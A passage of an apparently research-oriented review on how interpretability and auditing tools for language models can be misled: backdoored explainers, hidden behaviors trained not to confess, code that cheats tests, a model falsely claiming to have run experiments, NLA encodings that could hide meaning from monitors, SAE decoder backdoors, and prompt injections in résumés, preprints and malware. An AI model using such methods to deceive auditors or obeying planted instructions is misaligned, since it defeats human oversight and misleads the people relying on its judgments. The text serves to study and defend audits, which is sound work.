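| Answer and explanation | Unsupported Groundedness | 0.63–0.67 | 46–63% | 10% |

Camouflaged explanations reduced the simple test's performance to roughly chance or worse. The more demanding test recovered some of the loss, but it still missed 43 to 51 percent of attacks even when Liu and Zou let it flag 20 percent of clean texts. This test relies on the backdoored classifier to judge its own evidence, and an exact quotation can still have had no influence on the answer. The quoted passage may even contain the cue.

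Liu and Zou's classifier explained its own answers, so one poisoned dataset could teach it both an answer and a justification for it. In feature labeling, the explainer is usually a separate model that the attacker has not trained. The attacker would have to plant data that gives the target model activations that mislead the explainer, which is presumably much harder. Activation oracles have less of this protection because researchers build them from a copy of the target model. An oracle could therefore inherit whatever someone planted in the target, though nobody seems to have tested this.

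### Traces that planted training leaves behind

Planted training can also make a model easier to investigate. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned for one narrow purpose, such as believing false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 random web texts that had nothing to do with that purpose, and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens:

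$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{x} \big(h^{\text{tuned}}_j(x) - h^{\text{original}}_j(x)\big)$$

Here $j$ is the token's position, $x$ is a text and $N$ is the number of texts. Averaging should cancel out most of what is particular to any one text and leave what the fine-tuning added to all of them. Minder and colleagues decoded this average difference into words. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they added the difference to the model's activations during generation, it produced text resembling its fine-tuning data.

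They gave this information to an auditing agent built on GPT-5. After asking the models five questions, the agent identified at least the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91 percent of them. An agent that could only chat with the models managed 39 percent, even with 50 questions. This evidence comes directly from an interpretability tool that used the middle layer, so middle layers can carry signs of planted data even though *Layer of Truth* reported damage in late layers.

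The traces depend on how narrow the training is. Minder and colleagues think they are a form of overfitting, because when every training example shares a theme, the model can improve by representing that theme all the time. Mixing ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the traces. Adding one ordinary text for every ten narrow ones weakened them considerably, and with equal amounts the agents no longer reliably found even the broad purpose of the training. The mixture also made some models learn the false facts less well, most of all a small Llama model.

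Planted web text is far more diluted than the planted data in any of these mixtures. The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained had about 620,000 ordinary tokens in its training data for each planted one. The traces are therefore useful against a developer or supplier who fine-tunes a model carelessly, but there is little reason to expect them from planted web pages.

### Why some planted behaviors are easier to audit

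The form of the planted data matters too. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user or favoring one country's interests. They planted each of 14 behaviors in two ways, with 40,000 synthetic documents describing it or with 3,000 conversations demonstrating it. They also trained every model not to confess, either by having it imitate evasive answers or, more strictly, by also penalizing confessions. An auditing agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model and submitted ten guesses.

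Averaged across its tools, the agent found the behavior in 51.3 percent of runs on document-trained models with the milder secrecy training, but in only 22.2 percent on demonstration-trained models with the stricter kind. The most effective tool had the target continue plain text without the usual chat format. It raised the success rate on document-trained models to between 83 and 87 percent, probably because models trained on documents tend to reproduce them.

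Some of the gap between documents and demonstrations may come from dilution. Sheshadri and colleagues mixed the 3,000 demonstrations with 3,000 ordinary conversations, and Minder and colleagues found that this kind of mixing hides traces. An attacker may also face a trade-off between persistence and concealment. Hu and colleagues found that planted prose survived clean training better than imitated conversations did, so the form that lasts longest may also be the easiest to audit. However, the Sheshadri and Hu studies planted very different behaviors at very different stages of training.

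Tools that look inside the model did worse than the best prompting tools. On document-trained models with the milder secrecy training, they raised the agent's average success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On demonstration-trained models they made almost no difference, and with the stricter secrecy training they slightly lowered the agent's success. SAE features helped little overall but were useful in some cases. One document-trained model was hostile to AI regulation, and the agent discovered this in one of 16 runs by chatting, in eight with SAE features and in 14 with an activation oracle. The features it saw were about AI governance and criticism of government, so here the explanations correctly suggested the model's hostility despite the planted training.

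### Correct evidence that does not help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool can reveal good evidence about a behavior without making the agent more successful. They call this the *tool-to-agent gap*. Sometimes the agent neglected the tool, as with plain-text continuation, which it never used in two-thirds of the runs where it was available. The agent did much better when another model wrote the inputs for it.

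Misleading evidence also drew the agent away from questions that would have worked. One tool altered the target model's activations to make its answers more honest, but the altered model often generated confessions to faults it did not have. The agent followed these false leads, and its overall success rate fell from 35.5 to 22.3 percent. No attacker was involved, but an attacker who wanted to waste audit effort would try to produce the same result.

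In other runs the agent had the right clue but did not understand what it meant. One target cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that passed only the specific tests it had seen. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never checked for cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap may narrow as agents improve.

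## Experiments that tamper with the interpretability tool itself

In the experiments described so far, the tools worked as intended and the damage came from their inputs. An attacker could also change the tool itself. In 2026, researchers published studies of what can go wrong inside NLAs, activation oracles and SAEs. Their results come from real interpretability tools for language models, so they are more direct evidence than most of the earlier results, although only the SAE study was meant to produce an attack.

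### Starting an NLA on altered descriptions

An NLA gets its readable style from the descriptions by Claude that both of its halves train on at the start. For each of about 500,000 snippets of text, Claude guesses what a model would be thinking about at the end of the snippet, and in practice it mostly describes the snippet. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points to a second influence, a penalty during the main training that discourages the verbalizer from drifting away from this style. If $\pi$ is the verbalizer and $\pi_0$ is the verbalizer as it was when the main training began, the quantity to minimize is

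$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \text{AR}(z)\|^2 + \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the verbalizer's next-word predictions have moved from where they started, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Whoever supplies the starting descriptions therefore sets a style that the penalty tends to preserve during later training.

Zhang and Turner tested how much of that style survives. They used Anthropic's published code to train several NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and changed only the instructions Claude received for writing the descriptions. To save money and time, they used 20,000 documents, a fifth as many as Anthropic used. Their control, with normal descriptions, reached an FVE of 0.70, compared with 0.75 for Anthropic's version.

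Their mildest change was to end every description with the same irrelevant sentence, the Roman senator Cato's line that Carthage must be destroyed. When the main training began, the verbalizer was adding the sentence to every explanation, but the sentence disappeared completely within the first 100 of 780 steps. Explanations are limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that is the same for every activation uses some of them without helping the reconstructor tell activations apart.

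They then had Claude work a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves, for instance by comparing the structure of a list to the city's merchant networks. This sentiment was harder to separate from the useful content, but it did not last much longer. Carthage appeared in 9 percent of explanations after 100 steps and 0.6 percent after 200. At the end, two explanations in 1,000 still mentioned it, neither with affection, and one of those only guessed that the text was about a graduation at Carthage College.

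Someone who wanted an NLA to repeat a slogan or express a general mood would therefore probably fail. False descriptions had a different effect. Zhang and Turner asked Claude for untrue statements related to each snippet, and Claude mostly complied. A reconstructor trained on these descriptions rebuilt activations from them with an FVE of only 0.33, compared with 0.61 for normal descriptions. The main training then closed nearly all of this gap. To test whether it had also made the explanations truer, the researchers ran both NLAs on 1,000 new texts and had Claude Opus 4.8 grade each claim against the text.

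| Starting descriptions | Plausible claims before the main training | Plausible claims after it | Final FVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 21% | 7.6% | 0.70 |
| False | 0.08% | 0.7% | 0.68 |

"Plausible" here means true of the text, because nobody knows for certain what the target model was computing. The NLA that started on false descriptions became only very slightly more truthful during the main training. The control became less truthful during training, and Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found a similar decline in three other training runs in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*.

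### How false text can carry a good reconstruction

Zhang and Turner suggest two reasons why an NLA can rebuild activations so well from text that is almost entirely wrong.

The reconstruction may depend mostly on a few true details. An NLA explanation usually has three paragraphs, the last of which is about the final token of the text. Removing that paragraph ruins the reconstruction, but removing the other two hardly affects it. Claude had nearly always quoted the end of the snippet correctly, even when told to say only false things, so the false descriptions kept the part that matters most for reconstruction. Zhang and Turner also trained an NLA whose starting data contained only the last paragraphs, and it reached an FVE of 0.67 in 540 steps.

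The false claims may also work as a code. Claude probably invents different falsehoods for a text about baking than for one about dogs, so the reconstructor could learn which falsehoods go with which texts. Zhang and Turner compare this to subliminal learning, the effect that led the model mentioned earlier to prefer cats after training only on number sequences.

A code of this kind could in theory be perfect. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can rule it out. Let $\sigma$ be any consistent, reversible rewriting of texts, such as swapping the words "fraud" and "poker" wherever they appear. If the verbalizer writes $\sigma(z)$ instead of $z$, and the reconstructor undoes the swap before it reads, then

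$$\text{AR}\big(\sigma^{-1}(\sigma(z))\big) = \text{AR}(z)$$

The reconstructed activation and the FVE are unchanged, but an auditor who takes the explanations at face value will now read about poker whenever the target model is processing fraud.

NLAs may not develop such a code, even though it is possible. Denamganaï looked for signs of one in the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B by having a reconstructor from a different family of NLAs read their explanations. For the Qwen NLA, the outside reconstructor did no worse than the one trained alongside the verbalizer. For the Gemma NLA, the original reconstructor did better on some of the tests, which suggests that the verbalizer and reconstructor had developed a partly private way of using words. Nobody seems to have run this test on an NLA with false starting data, where it would help decide whether a code or the true details explain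 the result. The run with only the last paragraphs favors the true details, because it got within 0.03 of the control, which leaves little for a code to explain.

Other starting texts lead to much the same final score. In a quick follow-up, an NLA was first trained to quote the last 64 tokens of each text. It quoted them poorly, and its FVE was only 0.19 when the main training began, compared with 0.35 for a new control, but both ended at 0.67.

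None of these experiments has yet produced a reassuring label for a harmful feature. Zhang and Turner made every description false, so an auditor who compared a few explanations with their texts would soon notice. An attacker hiding a deception feature would need descriptions that are false about deception and accurate elsewhere. The Carthage results do not show that training would remove such descriptions. Training removed the slogan because it was the same for every activation, but text that consistently describes deception as something else helps the reconstructor recognize those activations. Training might therefore leave that text in place, though this is a guess that no published experiment has tested.

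The results may also not carry over to better NLAs. Qwen2.5-7B is a dated model, and the NLA that Anthropic trained for Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified the theme of a text about 64 percent of the time. A larger NLA might resist false starting data, or it might have more accuracy to lose. Longer training may not help, since Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that ordinary NLAs improved on every auditing test early in training but could get worse on some with extended training.

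### Oracles that learn not to report a word

An activation oracle can acquire a blind spot without anyone giving it false data. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found this using target models fine-tuned to play a guessing game. Each was a copy of Qwen3-8B that gave hints about one secret word ("leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book") without saying it. They then trained an oracle on activations from each copy, and a base oracle on activations from the original model. Every oracle had the same questions, answers and training settings, so only the model that supplied the activations differed.

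In this experiment, the oracle trained on the target model's own activations was the worst at reading that model, though an auditor might expect it to be the best. The table shows how often each kind of oracle named the exact word, averaged over the five words. "Game only" means the target's fine-tuning data consisted entirely of the game, and "half ordinary" means half of it was ordinary conversation.

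| Target model's training | What the target was doing | Base oracle | Oracle trained on another word | Oracle trained on the same word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game only | Giving a hint | 94% | 71% | 35% |
| Game only | Thinking of the word without revealing it | 82% | 51% | 18% |
| Game only | Answering a demand to reveal the word | 74% | 50% | 18% |
| Game only | Giving a fixed, neutral reply | 68% | 4% | under 1% |
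| Half ordinary | Giving a hint | 78% | 73% | 66% |
| Game only, plus refusals | Giving a hint | 44% | 39% | 37% |

The paper presents the figures in the top row as averages over all the situations, but they match its detailed results for hints alone. Hints are also the easiest case, since the text of the hint helps reveal the word. A neutral reply such as "I understand" contains no clue, and on those replies, oracles trained on any of the word-hiding models almost always failed. This looks like a general loss of ability rather than a failure to detect one particular word. The gap in the bottom row is small because that target often refused to give a hint, which made the word hard for every oracle to find.

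A further test shows that the blind spot is in the oracle. Bersia and Gaintseva trained one target to hide both "leaf" and "moon", and gave its activations to the oracles they already had. When the target was giving hints, the oracle trained on the leaf model assigned "leaf" an average probability of 1.1 percent, while the one trained on the moon model assigned it 6.9 percent. For "moon", the moon oracle averaged 14.3 percent and the leaf oracle 23.9 percent. Each oracle did worse on the word from its own training, although both read the same activations.

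The oracle's internal activations still seemed to encode the missing word. A probe that read them could pick the right word out of five about 93 percent of the time during hints, much the same as for the base oracle. But the probe was trained and tested on activations from the same ten targets, so it might have learned to recognize each target by some other trace of its fine-tuning, which weakens the evidence.

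An intervention gives better support. Each oracle is the original Qwen3-8B with weights added during its oracle training. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the added weights from layers 18 to 23, out of 36, the average probability of the right word rose to between 1.5 and 3 times its previous level for all five words. This would be unlikely if the activations gave the oracle no information about the word. The tests used only 20 hints per word, and removing the weights recovered only part of the lost probability, but the results suggest that training had changed what the oracle reports more than what it can detect.

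The likely reason is similar to what happened with the sentence about Carthage. Activations from the leaf model nearly always carry some trace of "leaf", but the oracle's training questions were about other things, and "leaf" was presumably almost never the right answer. Using the trace would have led to more mistakes, so the oracle learned to disregard it during training. Bersia and Gaintseva did not test this explanation directly.

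An auditor could not rely on the oracle's uncertainty as a warning. In one example, the leaf oracle gave its preferred answer a probability of 86 percent and the correct word 28 percent. The base oracle was less confident in its preferred answer, at 80 percent, but gave the correct word 63 percent.

### What a deliberate blind spot would require

Nobody was attacking these oracles. To produce the same effect on purpose, an attacker would need some control over the oracle's training activations. The publisher of a ready-made oracle has that control. A developer under audit also has it if the auditor, to be thorough, trains a new oracle on the developer's model, and the auditor's own training would then create the blind spot.

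The concept to be hidden would also have to be present in nearly all of those activations without being the answer to the training questions. A secret codeword, or perhaps a hidden goal, might meet this condition if the model represents it in every context. Deception fits less well because a model reading ordinary text is usually not deceiving anyone. Its deception feature would therefore be active on only some training examples, and training would be less likely to teach the oracle to ignore it.

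Diluting the target's fine-tuning data with ordinary conversation would be another obstacle. When half of the data was ordinary conversation, the gap between how often the base oracle and the oracle trained on the same word found it shrank from 59 percentage points to about 12 for hints. The gap stayed large for neutral replies, where the base oracle still found the word 84 percent of the time and the other oracle 15 percent. All of these results come from one model, five everyday words and a game, so they may be a poor guide to secrets that a real model has learned by itself.

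As a simple precaution, an auditor who has access to the model from before its fine-tuning can train the explainer on that version. The base oracle had never seen activations from a word-hiding model and still did best. NLAs can also transfer this way. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied NLAs trained on four original models, unchanged, to twelve fine-tuned copies that hid the words "moon", "ship" or "snow". The secret word appeared in the explanations at 14 to 27 percent of the token positions. This approach is also cheaper, because training a new verbalizer for every copy would cost more than the audit. But it works only if an earlier version exists and is itself clean, and an outside auditor may receive only the finished model.

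### A backdoor in an SAE's decoder

*Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* describes tampering that leaves every label as accurate as before. Ahlers and colleagues changed the decoder of published SAEs so that a language model would behave differently whenever it was run with the altered SAE. When asked for a program, the model added a line that prints a greeting, which was harmless and easy to count. They altered the SAEs at every layer of three open models, one layer at a time, and tested each altered SAE on 139 programming tasks. The models never added the line without an SAE or with the original SAE.

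| Model | Layers tested | Lowest rate | Median rate | Highest rate | Rise in reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 84.2% | 92.4% | 98.6% | 0–0.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 28 | 66.9% | 87.8% | 95.0% | 0.6–4.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 50.4% | 88.1% | 97.8% | 0–2.8% |

Each rate is the share of answers that contained the line. The error figures come from three layers in each model, chosen from those where the backdoor worked well.

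If the tampering changes each feature's direction by $\Delta W_i$ and the decoder's constant term by $\Delta b$, the SAE's output $\hat{x}$ becomes

$$\hat{x}' = \hat{x} + \Delta b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,\Delta W_i$$

The encoder's values $f_i(x)$ are unchanged, so the explainer receives the same exemplars and writes the same label, which gets the same score. Ahlers and colleagues did not run the standard test of automatically written labels, because their change could not directly affect it.

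The labels are correct, but a label such as "requests for Python code" describes only the text on which the feature is active, not what the decoder adds to the model's activation when the feature is on. An auditor who checks a hundred labels against fresh text and finds them all accurate has therefore tested only the encoder. These accurate labels could still mislead the auditor into trusting the whole SAE. The constant term $\Delta b$ does not belong to any feature, so no label could describe it.

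The change could still show up in the lists of promoted output words that some explainers receive, because those lists depend on the decoder's directions. Ahlers and colleagues did not check whether the difference would be large enough to appear in an explanation.

The usual measures of SAE quality also did little to reveal the tampering. A small shift in the right direction can greatly change what a model writes while barely changing the reconstruction error. In an invented example, the original error has length 20 and the tampering adds a shift of length 3 at a right angle to it. The squared error rises from 400 to 409, or about 2 percent, which is well within the range Ahlers and colleagues measured. They also measured how much of each model's ability to predict text survived with the SAE in place. The tampering hardly changed this share for Gemma and Llama, but lowered it at all three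 layers for Qwen. The largest drop was from 77 to 60 percent, which an auditor who had the original SAE for comparison would surely notice.

The programming test did not clearly reveal the backdoor. With the altered SAE, the share of tasks solved fell by a median of 1.4 percentage points for Gemma and 0.4 for Qwen. It rose by 12.2 points for Llama, because the original SAE had badly damaged the model and the altered one did less harm. Someone choosing between the two Llama SAEs based on this test might therefore have picked the one with the backdoor.

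### Why the SAE has to be part of the running model

A tampered decoder has no effect when an auditor only reads features. To read them, software copies an activation from the target model and runs the encoder on the copy, while the model continues with the original. Labeling features, searching the labels and flagging transcripts on which a feature was active all work this way. The backdoor takes effect only when someone replaces the model's activation with the decoder's output, $\hat{x}'$, which later layers then use.

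Auditors may do that to test whether a deception feature causes the target's dishonesty, by turning the feature down and seeing whether the target becomes more honest. With a tampered SAE in place, they observe the behavior of the model and the SAE together, so they could blame the target for something the SAE caused. More worryingly, the SAE could make the target behave better during the test, and the developer would then release the model without the SAE. Ahlers and colleagues planted only an addition to code, so whether a decoder could hide a target's bad behavior is an open question.

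The way the auditor inserts the SAE also matters. Ahlers and colleagues used its output alone and discarded whatever it had failed to reconstruct. An auditor can instead add the reconstruction error back, which gives

$$\hat{x}' + (x - \hat{x}') = x$$

as long as the auditor changes no features. The tampering then cancels out completely. If the auditor turns one feature up or down, only the altered direction of that feature has any effect, and a backdoor that depends on many features at once would probably be much weaker. This follows from the arithmetic, and Ahlers and colleagues did not test it.

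The basic backdoor is easy to catch because the model adds the same line to most of the programs it writes, so running a few prompts with and without the SAE would expose it. Ahlers and colleagues recommend such comparisons, as well as signed files that make a substituted SAE easier to detect, but tested neither. They also tried a version meant to add the line when the prompt gave the year as 2024 but not when it gave 2023. It was usually unreliable. The median share of tasks on which the model behaved as intended in both years was 9 percent for Gemma, 10 percent for Qwen and 14 percent for Llama. But it worked at some of Gemma's early layers. At layer 6, the model added the line on 98.6 percent of tasks dated 2024 and on none dated 2023, so an auditor who tested that SAE only on prompts dated 2023 would have missed the backdoor.

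## Cases from deployed systems that read untrusted text

Tampering with an explainer does harm only if somebody relies on its explanations. Anthropic now relies on them when it audits models before release. It used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), its post announcing the method.

One of those audits found a fault in the training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Korean or another language. In the Russian case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found NLA explanations suggesting that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The user had mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. The explanations led them to the cause, a batch of training examples with prompts that had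 been translated into English and answers that had not. This case counts in favor of explainers, although nobody had designed the data to mislead one.

Anthropic also uses NLAs to estimate how often a model suspects it is being tested without saying so. The explanations showed signs of suspicion 16 percent of the time in a test of destructive coding and on 26 percent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The figure was below 1 percent in real conversations from users who had let Anthropic train on their data.

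In more recent audits, other models do more of the reading. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes how an investigator built on Claude used an NLA to search flagged transcripts for places where the model's internal state differed from its words. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups. In one transcript, Mythos 5.1 claimed that its new game strategy had won "in my runs", though it had no way to run anything. The NLA's text for those tokens described an invented experiment.

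By November, readings from interpretability tools were being turned into a score. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the process for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge model grades it from 1 to 10. A grade of 6 or more means the readings connect an internal state to something the model did. For awareness of being tested, 43 percent of transcripts reached that grade, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that confusing wording and incomplete disclosure leave the real prevalence unclear. Because this published safety figure depends on one model's reading of another model's report, a false description from an interpretability tool could affect the figure even if no one quotes the description.

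Anthropic's researchers treat NLAs as fallible. They read NLA explanations for recurring themes rather than single claims, and try to confirm a finding by another method before they fully trust it. In the auditing game with the chocolate recipes, agents with NLAs found the hidden motive in only 12 to 15 percent of attempts, compared with less than 3 percent without them.

### Who wrote the text these tools read

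An outsider can interfere only where an outsider's words enter the process, and the uses differ a good deal in this respect.

| Use | Who wrote the text | Which model reads the text itself |
|---|---|---|
| Feature labels on Neuronpedia | Mostly strangers on the web | The explainer |
| NLAs on simulated safety tests | Mostly Anthropic and its models | Only the target model |
| NLAs on real conversations | Users, along with Claude | Only the target model |
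| Investigator with an NLA | Depends on the transcript | The target model and the investigator |

Public feature labels are the most exposed, because the exemplars go directly into the explainer's prompt. A user's sentence can influence an NLA only through the target model's activations. Even a standard benchmark may contain outsiders' writing. SWE-bench Verified consists of real bug reports from GitHub, though the people who wrote them could not have known that an NLA would be involved.

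The investigator may be the weak point in the newer audits because it reads the transcript as well as the NLA's output. A coding agent's transcript can include web pages, code and comments from any source, and an instruction in any of these could reach the investigator without passing through an activation. Simulated tests carry much less of this risk because the people running the audit control their contents.

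### Instructions hidden in résumés

People already plant instructions for models that judge documents. In *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI* (2025), Akdemir and Levy report finding such instructions in real résumés on Indeed, the job site where they work. In every case they identified, the applicant had used tiny white text that a recruiter would not notice. Many applicants had copied phrases that circulate online, which told the model to ignore its instructions and call the applicant an excellent candidate. The paper prints 13 examples, too few to estimate how common the practice is.

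Indeed was considering language models for a task that resembles feature labeling. The model reads a résumé and labels each of an employer's criteria from 0 to 4, where 0 means the résumé contains no evidence for that criterion. Akdemir and Levy had Google's Gemini 2.5 generate ten new injections based on the real ones, then reviewed and edited them. They put three copies of one injection into each résumé and counted an attack as successful if it caused a statistically significant fall in the share of 0 labels. Each test covered 50 job-applicant pairs and 485 criteria in total. They tried every injection on five OpenAI models with 24 combinations of prompt and output format.

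| Model | Successful attacks, all setups | Worst setup | Best setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52.1% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 48.7% | 90% | 20% |
| o3-mini | 20.8% | 60% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.6% | 40% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0.8% | 10% | 0% |

These percentages are shares of tests, so 52.1 percent does not mean that half the applicants would have received a better label. The tests ran offline, so they give no evidence that any real applicant gained from the trick. The injection closest to the real examples, a plain order with a claim that the candidate was outstanding, succeeded in 17 percent of tests. Injections that invoked an authority, threatened the model or posed as a system message succeeded in 37 to 47 percent, and appeals to sympathy in 8 to 31 percent.

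When the prompt did not warn about injections or mark the résumé as untrusted, attacks succeeded in 34 to 54 percent of tests. The best defense put the résumé in the user's message, between tags marking it as untrusted, and warned before and after it that the applicant was trying to manipulate the result. This cut the rate to 4 percent, and the attacks that still succeeded were all on GPT-4.1 nano. The warning did little harm on clean résumés, except that o4-mini sometimes refused to answer, but Akdemir and Levy did not measure whether it made the labels less accurate in other ways. An explainer might react differently, since a warning about manipulation could affect how it describes a deception feature.

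The gap between models is probably the most useful result for anyone labeling features. Labeling millions of features is expensive, which pushes researchers toward small models. The models in the table are now dated, but a rate measured on the strongest model available could still be a poor guide to the rate for the model that writes the labels.

### Papers and malware

Some scientists have tried to manipulate AI peer reviewers in the same way. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported finding hidden instructions in 17 preprints from authors at 14 institutions in eight countries. The authors used white text or very small type to hide instructions asking AI reviewers for a favorable review. One author defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who secretly leave the work to AI. Seventeen papers is a tiny share of a year's preprints, but the search could have missed instructions with different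 wording. The discovery did not show that the instructions had changed any review. In the laboratory tests described earlier, planted instructions changed reviewers' scores more easily than their written remarks.

In June 2025, the security company Check Point described a malware sample containing text that instructed any AI analyst to report that it had found no malware. This case is closer to an attack that makes an interpretability tool produce a reassuring label. Check Point tried the sample on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and neither followed the instruction. The single sample looked like a prototype, so it is evidence that somebody had the idea, but not that the method was common.

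These three cases, none of which involved an interpretability tool, show that people will plant instructions without knowing whether a model will read them, because hiding a sentence takes almost no effort. The applicant, the scientist and the malware author each stood to gain from one particular judgment. Most people who post on the web gain nothing when an interpretability tool mislabels a feature, but a developer under audit could gain a lot, and would be planting text in material it already controls.

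An explainer could also follow an instruction written for another AI system, even if the writer did not know that the feature being explained existed. Some of the résumé texts addressed any AI that read them, and a web corpus may well contain similar lines. Extracting plain text usually discards fonts and colors, so words that were invisible on the page look like any others in an exemplar. The risk would be greatest for a feature that is active on attempts to manipulate AI systems, because its strongest exemplars would be injections. An explainer that followed one might label the feature "well-qualified job applicants".

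### How often current models obey

The best recent figures come from agents, which can do more damage than an explainer and are tested more. Anthropic reports results for Claude Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1, on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. The benchmark contains 1,804 attacks that try to make an agent do something harmful, such as leak private data or send money. Gray Swan took them from public competitions like the one that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe, choosing attacks that worked across many models.

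Against Fable 5.1, an attacker succeeded 0.1 percent of the time with one attempt, 0.7 percent with 10, and 1.0 percent with 15. For Claude Opus 5, released in July, the figures were 0.4, 3.6 and 4.8 percent. Among other developers' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant, at 9.2 percent after 15 attempts, and most were between 24 and 53 percent. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without protections specific to injection, while the other models may have had some. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, so the Fable figures are for the previous version.

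Anthropic acknowledges that testing against a fixed list of attacks tends to overstate a model's robustness, so it also reports tests designed to be harder. In three of the four tests below, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on the same scenarios used in the test. The browser attacks came from testing an older Claude model.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken | Scenarios broken with added safeguards |
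|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating a computer screen | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Browsing | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |
| Coding | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |

Every successful attack in the two coding tests came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers in place of Fable 5.1 when a safety classifier detects material about cyberattacks. The coding results are much worse than the 0.1 percent mostly for this reason. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself in the harder test and followed none of the injected instructions, though those requests may have been easier, since they had not set off the classifier.

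This substitution could affect labeling if a lab used Fable 5.1 as its explainer. Exemplars for a feature about hacking might trigger the classifier, and the less resistant model would then write the label. Whether this happens would depend on how the lab accesses the model, and nobody appears to have tested it.

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attackers typed an injection directly into the chat, but attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Exemplars are also outside content, even when a pipeline pastes them into the user's message.

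### From attempts to labels

A rate of 0.1 percent sounds negligible, and for a single feature it nearly is. But an explainer may write millions of labels. If $N$ is the number of features, $q$ the share with a planted instruction among their exemplars, and $p$ the chance that the explainer obeys it, the expected number of false labels is

$$N \times q \times p$$

The unrounded rate for Fable 5.1 on Gray Swan's benchmark was five successes in 7,124 attempts, or 0.07 percent. If attempts are independent, 15 of them should succeed at least once with probability

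$$1 - (1 - 0.0007)^{15} \approx 1.0\%$$

which agrees with the measured figure. Working backward in the same way gives rough rates per attempt for the other developers' models. The table applies them to Anthropic's largest SAE, with 34 million features, first for an attacker who reaches 1,000 features and then for one who reaches 1 percent of them.

| Explainer as resistant as | Chance per attempt | False labels, 1,000 features reached | False labels, 340,000 features reached |
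|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 0.7 | about 240 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.6% | 6 | about 2,200 |
| Most other frontier models tested | 1.8–4.9% | 18–49 | about 6,000–17,000 |

Someone posting comments could not reach 340,000 features, but a supplier who controls the corpus perhaps could. Even then, the false labels would be scattered across features about cooking and punctuation as well as the few that an auditor cares about. Low rates therefore matter most when an attacker wants to waste auditors' effort or make a whole set of labels untrustworthy. They also matter for stray instructions, which reach features without anyone targeting them.

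All these rates are for harmful actions, so they may understate how often an explainer would obey a harmless-looking request. The résumé tests, where the goal was only a better label, suggest this, but they used weaker models. The system card figures apply more directly to an auditing agent, which is usually a frontier model reading transcripts and tool output.

An attacker who needs one particular deception feature mislabeled would do better to practice first. Anthropic considers its 200-attempt tests harsher than real conditions, because a real attacker usually does not know the target system and risks detection with each try. Neither limit applies when a labeling pipeline is public, because the attacker can run the same prompt and explainer privately and submit only a passage that worked. At a success rate of 0.07 percent per attempt, and assuming independent attempts, about 1,000 tries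 would give an even chance of finding one. That passage might still fail in the auditor's run, where the same explainer may answer differently and the passage may appear beside other exemplars.

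## Ways to keep planted text from steering the explainer

Even after testing a passage in private, an attacker still has to get it into the auditor's corpus, have it selected as an exemplar and use it to mislead the auditor's own explainer. Defenders can make each step harder. Security researchers have tested many defenses for the last step on chatbots and agents, but apparently nobody has tested any defense on an explainer under attack. The measures for the corpus and for choosing exemplars are therefore proposals, supported by calculations and by accidental failures in pipelines that nobody attacked.

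### Controlling the corpus

The simplest proposal is for auditors to use their own probing corpus, so that a developer or data supplier cannot choose which passages the explainer receives. The auditor needs access to the target model and its SAE, and has to run perhaps ten million tokens through them. A more serious problem is that the corpus may be a poor match for the SAE. Paulo and colleagues showed, by changing the dataset, that a poorly chosen corpus can leave many features without exemplars. Such a corpus could therefore lose more labels than an attack would.

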